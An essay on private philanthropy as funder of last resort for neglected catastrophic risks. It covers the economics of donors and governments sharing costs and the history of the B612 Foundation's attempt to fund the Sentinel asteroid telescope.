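# Private philanthropy as funder of last resort for neglected catastrophic risks

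## What a funder of last resort is

A funder of last resort is a donor who pays for work that governments, markets and other donors have not funded. Some of that work concerns catastrophic risks, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, an engineered pathogen, or an artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. Private donors have at times paid for much of the work on these risks, or have tried to, even though any of them could kill so many people that addressing them would seem to be a government's responsibility.

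Four organisations matter most here. The B612 Foundation, a California nonprofit founded by astronauts and scientists in 2002, tried to raise money for Sentinel, a space telescope that would have searched for dangerous asteroids. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington nonprofit that the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001. It works on nuclear threats and on biosecurity, which is the prevention of biological attacks, laboratory accidents and severe outbreaks. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the grantmaker that advises the couple. It dominates private funding for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters.

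### The comparison with a central bank

The term echoes "lender of last resort", the name for a central bank's role in a banking panic. *Central Bank Liquidity Policy in Modern Times* (Brooks, 2024) takes the classic doctrine from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873). Bagehot advised central banks to lend freely to banks that are sound but short of cash, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. He also wanted the central bank to say in advance that it would lend, since people who expect a rescue have less reason to panic.

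Some of this carries over to philanthropy. Just as a sound bank can fail because nobody will lend to it in a crisis, a sound project can fail because nobody can charge the people it would protect. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna warns that neglect alone is a poor reason to give, since a problem may lack money because it is too hard to make progress on. Her grantmakers therefore look for a credible plan and people with the expertise to carry it out. This is roughly like checking whether a borrower is solvent, and it is no easier than checking a bank, which has a balance sheet. Brooks reports that some economists doubt whether anyone can tell solvent banks from insolvent ones in a crisis.

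The analogy between a donor and a central bank breaks down on means and duty. A central bank can create money immediately and is backed by a government that can tax, whereas a donor can neither create money nor tax. A central bank also has a public duty to keep the financial system stable, although it still decides whether to lend to any individual bank. A donor who loses interest in asteroids has broken no obligation. Unlike a loan, a grant is not repaid, so the same money cannot fund the next rescue.

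A funder that announces its readiness to pay may discourage other donors from giving, whereas a similar promise would calm bank depositors. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, a 2014 post by the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she does best to give the charity nothing and spend her money elsewhere. The same is true for Bob if he learns that Alice will pay, so neither has much incentive to be honest with the other.

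Central bankers call their version of this worry moral hazard, meaning that firms take more risks when they expect a rescue. The Richmond Fed explains that charging a penalty rate on emergency loans is one way to make sure borrowers turn to the central bank last. A grant carries no interest rate, so a donor's nearest equivalent is to attach a condition, such as paying only if somebody else pays too.

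### Why governments spend little on rare disasters

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. It benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that even a large country that pays for this protection gets only a small part of its value. Most of the rest goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, and the unborn cannot help pay. The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids by itself, whereas restraint in an arms race may need every state to join.

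Inside a country, nobody in particular lobbies for the work. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a large stake will organise, while large groups mostly will not, because one member's effort changes little and members benefit whether or not they contribute. He noted that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. Such groups could still win a tariff at the expense of millions of consumers, while the National Consumers' League had enrolled a tiny fraction of one per cent of the country's consumers. An asteroid survey protects an even larger unorganised group, the whole population.

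Olson's theory cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have sometimes protected a large and scattered public. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives two examples: the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He argues that gradual harms give institutions time to react, as prices rise and damage accumulates, while a rare catastrophe may come without warning. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), he argues that this inability to learn from experience is the best reason to act in advance. He adds that experts tend to worry about such risks more than the public does, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. However, his 2005 review also cites research in which people overstate rare risks that they dread, so public fear could in principle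 exceed the danger.

Elections give governments a further reason to underspend on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Relief spending after a disaster, mostly direct payments to individuals, won votes for the president's party. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, won none on average, although they estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. One of their possible explanations is that voters cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. The political scientist Daniel Drezner similarly argues that politicians can hardly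 claim credit for preventing an existential crisis, because voters never see it happen.

In national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), large majorities of voters favoured more spending on prevention and preferred it to relief, even when the questions presented higher taxes or cuts to other programmes as the trade-off. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures, which matters because people give up nothing by supporting prevention in a survey. Yet the US government spends between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, and that officials wrongly believe voters do not care about it.

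The two findings are compatible, since people can't reward a policy they have never heard of, and in either case officials gain little by spending on prevention. But the difference matters a lot to a donor. If voters are indifferent, the donor would wait a long time for public money, whereas a modest grant might remedy scarce publicity or officials' mistaken beliefs. Both studies cover familiar disasters such as floods, storms and epidemics, so applying them to an asteroid or a hostile AI takes some extrapolation.

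Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use justifies far more spending for the sake of people now alive, whether or not one cares about distant generations. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is about 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

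Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their inputs are judgement calls, and readers may well think them too high. But even if they were ten times too high, these catastrophes would still threaten an American about as much as car accidents do, and road safety is widely accepted as a government responsibility.

### Replacing, bridging and testing

A donor acting as funder of last resort may be doing any of three jobs, and success means something different in each. One is to replace government permanently, paying for the work as long as anyone needs it. Another is to keep people and projects funded until public money arrives. The third is to test an idea by paying for a first version, so that a government can decide whether to adopt it.

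B612's Sentinel is the clearest attempt at replacement, since a private group planned to finance the kind of instrument that space agencies normally own. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, which began in 2015, look most like a bridge, although no government had promised to take over the funding. NTI's biosecurity work comes closest to testing, since it includes projects and institutions that governments might later adopt.

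Foundations give too little to replace federal funding as a general policy. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Are Foundations Responding to Federal Cuts* quotes Natalie Ross of the Council on Foundations, who puts foundation giving in 2023 at $103 billion and federal support to nonprofits at $303 billion. To replace the federal money, foundations would have had to give almost four times as much. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, published an article asking foundations to say publicly that they cannot replace government aid, citing scale, capacity and legitimacy. The federal and foundation totals cover everything from soup kitchens to hospitals, but a single telescope has a finite cost, and it was not absurd to think private donors might meet it. However, a spacecraft is a threshold good, a project that yields nothing until its full cost is raised.

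The political theorist Rob Reich thinks philanthropy's proper job is testing. In a July 2026 discussion, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he argues that even the richest donor cannot provide a successful programme to everyone for ever, so donors should pay for long experiments and then "audition" the results before a democratic public. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (which helps to fund Asterisk), finds this too narrow. He replies that governments and markets underfund many public goods, and that some of the people who would benefit have no vote in the country that could pay. His example is a malaria vaccine, whose beneficiaries have no representative to call in Washington. People not yet born are in the same position, though Berger does not press the point. Reich's position assumes that a government will eventually take up what donors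 have tested. If none does, the donor must either pay indefinitely or let the work end. If the donor keeps paying, what began as a test or a bridge becomes an unplanned replacement for government funding.

Tuna argues that foundations can fund research that may take decades to produce results, or may fail, because they don't have to justify their decisions to voters as governments do or answer to shareholders as companies do. She cites the research behind the birth control pill and the Green Revolution, which looked speculative when donors funded it. The same freedom lets a foundation withdraw its funding whenever it likes.

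### The vehicles for giving

The legal form of a donor's giving partly determines how long the money lasts and how much outsiders can learn about it. In the United States the traditional form is the private foundation, which must pay out about 5% of its assets a year and list its grants in a public tax return. Many foundations aim to pay out only this minimum, which allows a fortune to outlive its founder. Moskovitz and Tuna instead intend to spend down their fortune.

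Some rich donors give through a limited liability company, which is an ordinary business form. It has no minimum payout, need not publish its grants, and can invest for profit or spend on politics. But the owner gets no tax deduction for putting money in, only for what the company later gives to charity.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the full tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants at any time, with no annual minimum. Reich calls these funds a scandal because the sponsors earn fees on money that stays in the accounts. The funds hold roughly $300 billion, about half a year of American charitable giving. Berger is less concerned, as he believes they pay out around 20% a year on average, well above the foundations' 5%. Reich accepts a figure of 15 to 20% but notes that the industry doesn't publish accounts for individual funds,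 so a few that pay out quickly could hide many that are idle. Grants are also hard for researchers to trace because public filings name the sponsor and not the donor.

Pooled funds combine money from several donors and let a shared staff choose the grants. Some are large, like the Lead Exposure Action Fund at Coefficient Giving, while others fill small gaps. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argues that the Long-Term Future Fund can judge technical AI safety work by early-stage researchers outside the major institutions and help talented people move into the field.

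In the last arrangement, which is not a legal form, an adviser finds and recommends grants while the donor keeps the money until it is given. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and its founders have given away more than $5 billion while relying heavily on Coefficient Giving's research. Coefficient Giving also hosts pooled funds and advises other donors, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million of their money. Reich sees the appeal of this arrangement. In his experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but they can usually have only two of the three unless they hand the work to somebody else.

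Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can typically offer them AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If Coefficient Giving's own estimate is right, Good Ventures, the largest donor in the field, is leaving some of the better opportunities to others. Shared advice also makes it harder to measure funder concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from a few sources, because donors who follow the same adviser count as separate sources even though they may all be relying on that adviser's judgement.

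### What nobody observes

The evidence on whether donors can do a government's job comes from economic theory, the histories of Sentinel and of NTI's biosecurity work, grant records, the departures of large funders, statistical studies of other charitable fields, testimony from grantees and critics, and disclosures about the new money from AI companies. The critics also dispute whether such private power is legitimate. All of this evidence is limited because nobody observes what would have happened without the donor. Healy and Malhotra described the same problem for voters judging levees.

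Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a disease-surveillance project, and five years later a government starts paying for something similar. The project may have persuaded the government to act. The government may have been about to act anyway, so the donor provided at most five years of earlier protection. Or officials may have waited because the foundation was already addressing the problem, in which case the donor caused part of the delay. The grant record would look the same in all three cases. A funder's withdrawal provides slightly better evidence, because it shows whether anyone else steps in once the money stops. However, large funders do not leave at random, and their reasons for leaving may also deter others.

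## What economic theory predicts when donors and governments share a cost

Economists can calculate what would happen with and without a donor if they specify the preferences of everyone involved. The standard model comes from *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) and *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In this model, each person divides their income between private consumption and gifts to a public good. People care how much of the good there is, not who paid for it, and each decides what to give taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of gifts in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

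### Two donors and a tax

Suppose two donors each have an income of 100, and each one's welfare is their private consumption multiplied by the total the two give to a shared good. A donor who expects the other to give nothing does best by giving 50, because 50 × 50 is the largest product available. If they expect the other to give 20, their best gift falls to 40. Each extra unit from one donor leads the other to give half a unit less, and each donor's gift is the best response to the other's only when both give 33.3. Total giving is then 66.7, and each donor's welfare is about 4,444.

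Both would be better off if each gave 50. The good would get 100, the efficient amount, and each donor's welfare would be 50 × 100 = 5,000. But a donor who was sure the other would give 50 could cut their own gift to 25 and raise their welfare to 5,625, so the agreement would fail unless something enforced it.

In this example, taxing the donors to fund the good doesn't increase total spending on it. If the government takes 10 from each donor and spends the 20 on the good, each donor can cut their gift by 10, to 23.3. Each still consumes 66.7, and the good still gets 66.7 (20 from the government and 46.7 from gifts). Nothing either donor cares about has changed, so neither has a reason to adjust further. Public money has crowded out private money one for one.

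Warr's own theorem is about income transfers between donors. If 20 moves from the first donor to the second, their gifts become 13.3 and 53.3, and the total is still 66.7. The theorem holds even when the donors have different tastes, but only if everyone affected is already giving and nobody loses more than they were giving. The proof does not extend directly to several public goods at once.

Similar limits apply to taxes. A government that took 40 from each donor and spent the 80 would end private giving, but the good would still get 80, since nobody can cut a gift below zero. In *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) argue that this exception is important because voluntary gifts in a large economy fall far short of the efficient amount. Ten donors like the two above would give a total of 90.9, when the efficient amount is 500.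 A government that wants to provide anything near the efficient amount will soon spend more than donors can offset by giving less.

The result also depends on who pays the tax. If the 20 comes from people who give nothing to the good, each donor cuts their gift from 33.3 to 26.7 and the total rises to 73.3, so a third of the public money is a net addition. This version is more realistic for catastrophic risks than the one in which the donors pay the whole tax, because most taxpayers have never given to an asteroid survey.

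### Why crowding out is usually partial

The model predicts that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, as Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*. In the limit, only the richest give, according to a review of this literature by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. This prediction is plainly wrong for charity in general, since almost 70% of American households reported giving to charity, as Andreoni (2007) notes in *Charitable Giving*.

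The prediction is less absurd for a neglected risk. If one donor in the example had 160 and the other 40, the richer donor would give 80 and the poorer nothing. This roughly resembles AI safety, where one couple's fortune supplies much of the private money.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, explained ordinary giving by assuming that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. Social pressure, guilt and sympathy can have a similar effect. Paying a tax brings no such satisfaction, so donors do not treat government spending as a perfect substitute for their own gifts, and crowding out is incomplete. Suppose each donor's welfare in the example is also multiplied by the square root of their own gift. Each then gives 50 before the tax and 42.8 after it, so the government's 20 displaces about 14 of private gifts instead of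 all 20.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large foundations. Guilt and social pressure probably affect households more than professional grantmakers, and a grantmaker that looks for neglected problems may have a policy of withdrawing once a government starts funding them. Such a donor would fit the original model better than the average giver does, so estimates from ordinary charities would understate how much public money displaces its giving.

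Theory does not predict a single rate of crowding out, and measured rates also vary widely. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, where incomes vary at random and people know only their own, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. A charity that receives a government grant may also put less effort into fundraising, so gifts can fall even if donors do not react to the grant.

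### Projects that need their full cost

The discussion so far assumes that each extra dollar buys a little more of the good, but a threshold good, such as a space telescope, provides no benefit until it is fully funded. Suppose the telescope costs 100 and three donors each value it at 50. Their combined value of 150 exceeds the cost, so it is worth building, and they could each give about 33.3. A donor who then cut their gift to 30 would save 3.3 but lose a telescope worth 50 to them. Donors therefore have less reason to let others pay than they do with an ordinary public good, where giving slightly less only slightly reduces the benefit they receive.

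But there is another equilibrium in which nobody gives, because a donor who expects nothing from the other two would have to pay 100 for something worth 50. Even a willing donor may hold back for fear that the others will not follow and the money will be wasted.

A refund removes that fear. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a fund that buys the good if gifts cover the cost and otherwise returns every gift. To decide which equilibria were plausible, they discarded strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and required the remaining choices to make sense even if other people occasionally made small mistakes. Every equilibrium that passes these tests is efficient, so the three donors would build the telescope without government compulsion.

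The proof assumes complete information, meaning that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption, since a donor who is unsure of the others may pledge less and gamble that they will make up the difference. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, Bagnoli and McKee (1991) told the members of each group the threshold and one another's incomes and valuations, and the results supported the prediction of efficiency. Neither the fundraisers for a real telescope nor its donors know what it is worth to each potential donor.

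Money committed in advance can also help. If a fourth donor has already put 60 towards the telescope, only 40 remains, and any one of the other three would pay that alone because the telescope is worth 50 to each of them. It is then no longer an equilibrium for nobody else to give.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested both in a fundraising campaign for the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households in six groups of 500, and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer for a new environmental policy centre. The letters said that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and half the groups were promised a refund if the appeal fell short. The two groups told 10% gave a total of $581, while the two told 67% gave $3,260 and were the only groups to reach their targets. Refunds raised the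 total by about a fifth, through larger gifts rather than more donors.

The comparison suggests that a threshold project depends more on a large early commitment than on a promise of refunds, although these donors were giving tens of dollars toward a computer, a much smaller project than a spacecraft. Refunds also become harder to offer as a project grows. A charity raising money for something like Sentinel must pay engineers while it is still fundraising, and it can't return what it has already spent.

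A conditional pledge avoids part of that problem, because the donor keeps the money until others have committed enough. Conditions can also help with goods that have no threshold. Suppose the two donors in the first example each agree to pay half of whatever the other gives. Each then gets a dollar of the good for 50 cents, and both want a total of 100, the efficient amount. Some AI safety funders make matching offers on the same principle.

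Governments can also subsidize gifts. If the government pays half the cost of each gift and taxes both donors equally to cover the bill, the total in the example rises to 80. The subsidy costs 40, or 20 in tax from each donor. If the government had spent the same 40 directly on the good, the total would have stayed at 66.7. Andreoni and Bergstrom proved more generally that a higher subsidy rate increases the supply of the good when each person pays a fixed share of the government's bill. In two earlier models they examined, which had different tax rules, donors cancel out the subsidy as they cancel out a grant. The advantage of subsidies over grants therefore depends on how the government raises the money.

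### What a large donor does to a small one

A conditional offer works only if people believe that the donor would otherwise keep the money. A donor with a reputation for filling gaps will find it hard to convince them. Suppose a charity could use $10 million, a small donor is thinking of giving $1 million, and the only other interested donor is a very large one.

| Large donor's policy | Charity's total without the small gift | Total with the small gift | What the $1 million adds |
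|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Pay a fixed half of the gap | $5 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| Refuse to give | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Under the first policy, the small donor has in effect given $1 million to whatever the large donor funds next. Grantmakers call this funging, from "fungible". Funging does no harm if the small donor likes the large donor's other choices, but a donor with different priorities has little reason to give. If the large donor instead pays a fixed share, the small donor has a reason to give again, but the charity is left $4 million short, and the $6 million it raises achieves nothing if the project is a threshold good.

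GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, when it expected Good Ventures to give its recommended charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could have waited until the end of the year and then brought every charity to its exact target, whatever individuals had given. That would have made individual donors' choice of charity almost meaningless, so Good Ventures decided on and announced its grants before the giving season began. GiveWell's ideal solution for two equal donors was an honest agreement to pay half each.

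That year, a donor privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could usefully absorb $6.3 million in total, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had reduced its own recommendations to account for the gift, SCI would have ended with $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing. SCI would have received $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, partly because offsetting the whole gift would have punished the donor for being candid.

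Splitting also protects small donors less than it first appears to. A 2016 blog post, *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*, points out that an unfilled gap may carry over into the next year. In the example, the small donor's $1 million leaves a gap of $4 million instead of $5 million at the end of the first year. If the large donor again pays half, it gives $2 million in the second year instead of $2.5 million. This reduction cancels half of the small donor's effect, and half of what remains is lost each year after that.

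Hoffman makes a more basic objection in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He thinks it is needlessly adversarial to withhold money from a good charity for fear that other donors will take advantage, when they have shown no sign of doing so. He adds that a fair share should reflect how much larger Good Ventures is than the other donors. His objection seems right where small donors have little to contribute, because a 50% rule then leaves good work unfunded to protect a few gifts. It is less persuasive where the other possible funder is a government that could cover the whole cost.

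### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described the wider problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A helper would rather give aid than watch somebody go without, and a recipient who knows this has less reason to work or save. The helper might do better in the long run by sometimes refusing, but refusing also hurts the helper, so the recipient has no reason to believe a threat to withhold aid. One of Buchanan's remedies was to hand the decision to an agent who must follow a fixed rule.

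When a foundation pays for a public good, the government can be in the recipient's position. Suppose one donor in the two-donor example is a government that announces a final decision before the other donor chooses. The government does best by announcing that it will give nothing, because the other donor will then give 50. The total falls from 66.7 to 50, the government's welfare rises to 5,000, and the other donor's falls to 2,500.

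People in laboratory experiments behave less selfishly than theory predicts. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) compared simultaneous and sequential play in a related two-person game. In one version, total contributions were lower when one person moved first, as theory predicts. But the contributions were less lopsided than predicted, and first movers did not get the predicted advantage.

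In Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma, the person who declines to work is also the one who suffers if the helper refuses. But if a foundation stops paying for disease surveillance to make a health ministry pay, the risk falls on members of the public who had no part in the ministry's decision. This makes refusal harder to justify morally and gives the ministry more reason to expect the foundation to give in. Publishing an end date or announcing a fixed share in advance is a milder commitment, but it still fails if the government does not contribute.

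The dilemma also exists only if the government would have paid without the donor. Evidence that voters do not reward preparedness suggests that officials may neglect it whether or not a foundation funds it. In that case, a foundation's refusal to pay would only leave the work undone.

### Government failure and voluntary failure

Burton Weisbrod argued in the 1970s that elected governments provide roughly what the median voter wants, and that people who want more turn to nonprofits. A donor might therefore be needed even when a government is working as intended. Suppose five voters share the cost of asteroid surveys equally and would like total spending of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 500. A majority will back 20 against any other figure. The fifth voter may add private money, but probably not the full 480, because they must pay the whole cost of each addition instead of a fifth.

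Weisbrod's account describes the donors in this field rather well, since most people who pay to reduce the risk from asteroids or AI care about it much more than the typical voter does. But the account assumes that the majority gets what it wants, and the surveys by Gilens and colleagues give reason to doubt that. If the majorities in those surveys actually hold the views they reported, donors are paying for work that the median voter wants and the government has failed to provide.

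Lester Salamon turned the order round in the 1980s. In his view voluntary organisations usually respond to a problem first, and government steps in where they fall short. He named four "voluntary failures":

- Insufficiency: gifts seldom add up to enough, since people leave the cost to others, and they may dry up when the need is greatest.
- Particularism: donors favour particular groups or causes, so some get several charities and others none.
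- Paternalism: the people with the money decide what others need.
- Amateurism: well-meaning volunteers do work that needs trained professionals.

For a spacecraft, the obvious danger is insufficiency, meaning that donors raise too little money. Particularism and paternalism are more likely where one grantmaker supplies most of a field's money, since what it overlooks may get nothing. Amateurism applies less well to B612 and NTI, given their founders' backgrounds. Salamon's remedy was for governments to raise the money and nonprofits to deliver much of the work, which is close to what donors hope for when they provide bridge funding or test an idea.

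### Predictions that evidence can test

A donor's departure directly tests the crowding-out model, which predicts that others will replace part of the lost money. With two equal donors, the one who stays raises their gift from 33.3 to 50, replacing half of the loss. With ten equal donors, the remaining nine replace nine-tenths. Inequality lowers the share replaced. If the donor with 160 leaves, the poorer donor with 40 starts to give 20, a quarter of the missing 80. A concentrated field should therefore recover less of its money when a funder leaves than a field with many similar donors. Warm glow would reduce the replacement further, because donors who give for the satisfaction of giving respond less to gaps left by others.

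For threshold goods, the theory predicts that fundraising will either succeed or fall well short of its target, and that a large early commitment will often determine which happens. A spacecraft funded mainly by many modest, unconditional gifts would be evidence against the theory.

Theory is less clear about how a dominant funder affects other donors. If they expect it to fill every gap, they should give elsewhere and return when it announces a limit. But its grants may also persuade them that a project is sound or achievable, and they would then give more while it is funding the project and leave when it leaves. The timing of other donors' gifts around a large funder's arrival and departure could help distinguish these two effects.

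The Samaritan's dilemma predicts that governments will be slowest to pay when a donor's support has no end date, and quicker after the donor sets a condition or leaves. If officials would have neglected the problem anyway, the donor's terms should make little difference. Weisbrod's theory predicts that public money will arrive when the majority of voters starts to care more about a risk, as it might after a pandemic, whatever donors have been doing.

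## The Sentinel asteroid telescope

With Sentinel, B612 tried to take over the job Congress had given NASA of finding near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that pass within about 45 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. In 1994 a House committee asked NASA to catalogue those more than a kilometre across, which could cause worldwide damage, and by 2014 the agency had found about 95% of them. A 2005 law set a harder goal of finding 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

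The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) estimates that an object of that size would strike with the energy of about 150 megatons of TNT, and that one arrives about every 5,000 years. Smaller objects strike more often. The one that flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest near Tunguska in 1908 was perhaps 40 metres across, and NASA expects one like it every 250 to 500 years, which works out to a chance of 18% to 33% per century. Ed Lu, the former astronaut who ran B612, told the Senate in 2013 that the chance was about 30%, near the top of that range.

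Congress set the 2005 goal without funding it, and NASA's asteroid programme continued to receive about $4 million a year until 2009. Congress did tell NASA to compare ways of doing the survey, and NASA published the comparison in *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007). According to The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies* (2012), NASA found that ground telescopes would find only 83% of the objects by the deadline. A half-metre infrared telescope in a Venus-like orbit, if launched by 2013, would find 89% alone and meet the goal together with the ground telescopes. NASA nevertheless recommended no programme to meet the goal, which caused considerable controversy, according to the B612 Foundation's *NASA 2007 Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Study, Final Report* (2007).

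In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that NASA would miss the 2020 goal for lack of resources. It favoured a space telescope if speed mattered most and a large ground-based telescope if cost did, though the latter might take until 2030. By then Ball Aerospace, which had worked on NASA's Kepler and Spitzer space telescopes, had proposed a half-metre infrared telescope in a Venus-like orbit. The idea was already well developed when B612 took it up, but nobody had agreed to pay for it.

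### Design and contractor

B612 worked mainly on ways to deflect asteroids until 2011, when it decided to carry out the survey itself. It announced Sentinel on 28 June 2012. Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut and co-founder, said that government budgets were too tight for NASA to take on such a project, and that a private mission would be quicker and cheaper.

Lu (2013), in *Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives*, explained why Sentinel was designed as an infrared space telescope. Many asteroids are as dark as charcoal, which makes them hard to see in visible light, but they are warmer than the sky behind them and stand out in infrared. The telescope had to be in space because the atmosphere absorbs those wavelengths. Telescopes on Earth also can't look towards the Sun, and some of the asteroids that might hit us are in that direction for long periods. Sentinel would therefore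 have circled the Sun at about 0.7 of Earth's distance, looking outwards with the Sun behind it.

Sentinel would have photographed each patch of sky twice, an hour apart, and then taken another pair of images within 24 days. An onboard computer would have compared the two images in each pair and kept only the parts where something had moved, so that the data could be sent to Earth in about four hours of radio contact a week. B612 expected to find more than 90% of objects over 140 metres in six and a half years, and half of those over 50 metres.

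B612 planned a fixed-price contract with Ball, which was unusual. NASA and its contractors generally prefer cost-reimbursement contracts for scientific spacecraft, because the technology is new and the risks are hard to price. Lu (2013), in *Testimony to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation*, said that B612 wanted a fixed price because it needed a definite fundraising target and could not cover overruns. He thought Ball could accept one because Sentinel would reuse much of the design of Kepler and Spitzer. A fixed price was a sensible way to fund a threshold good, since donors can hardly agree to meet a threshold that keeps rising. But the cost of the mission was still under negotiation in March 2013, nine months after the announcement.

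Even a fully funded Sentinel would have replaced only part of what the government did. B612 planned to send the telescope's data to Earth through NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. The observations would then have gone to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which calculates orbits, and on to an office at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that calculates the chance of an impact. NASA pays for both. Donors were to buy the spacecraft, which was by far the most expensive part.

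### The fundraising

Lu told the Senate that B612 expected to raise about $450 million over 12 years, or $37.5 million a year, for everything from development to operations. The National Research Council had estimated that Ball's earlier version would cost $600 million. That figure came from a 2009 presentation by Harold Reitsema, a former Ball executive who later became Sentinel's mission director, so the two estimates were not independent. B612 hoped to save money through commercial contracting and a cheap SpaceX launch, but the project never got far enough to show whether these measures could cut the cost by a quarter.

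B612's tax filings, which SpaceNews examined in October 2015, show revenue of about $1.2 million in 2012 and just over $1.6 million in 2013. In 2013 the foundation spent more than $1.5 million, including the salaries of two employees and fees for consultants, and it ended the year with less than $1 million in assets. It needed $30 million to $40 million a year, according to *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*, a June 2015 Scientific American article reprinted from Nature. Its 2013 revenue was therefore about 4 or 5% of what it needed, and almost all of that went on running the organisation. At that rate, raising $450 million would have taken about 280 years.

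B612's spokeswoman declined to tell SpaceNews how much the foundation had raised for Sentinel in total. Fundraising may have improved in later years, but it can't have brought in enough to start building the telescope, because NASA said in 2015 that development had still not begun.

The shortfall came despite wide publicity about the danger from asteroids. In February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Lu testified at congressional hearings, in the Senate in March and the House in April. Yet B612's revenue rose by only about $400,000 that year. NASA's asteroid budget, which had been about $20 million a year since 2011, doubled to $40 million in fiscal year 2014, an increase roughly fifty times as large as B612's. The explosion may not have caused NASA's increase, since the agency was also planning to send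 astronauts to an asteroid at the time.

### The agreement with NASA

NASA and B612 signed a Space Act Agreement in May and June 2012. Under the agreement, which was to last ten years, NASA would provide technical advice and time on the Deep Space Network, and B612 would give NASA Sentinel's data and consult the agency before announcing any significant finding.

Under the agreement, neither party was to pay the other. When NASA ended it, the agency said it could "no longer afford to reserve funds" for Sentinel, but those funds were for NASA's own costs. The promised help was worth roughly $30 million, or about a fifteenth of the cost of the mission, according to *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, a 2015 Scientific American article from Nature. Most of it would have come only after launch. A NASA spokesman told SpaceNews that the agency had actually spent about $200,000 and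 500 hours of staff time.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists four milestones in the agreement: the start of Ball's contract in November 2012, the preliminary design review in October 2013, the critical design review in October 2014, and Sentinel's launch in December 2016. Lu signed the agreement on 19 June 2012, but nine days later B612 announced a launch in 2017 or 2018. By the spring of 2013 the planned launch date was July 2018, and by June 2015 it was late 2019, if substantial funding arrived soon.

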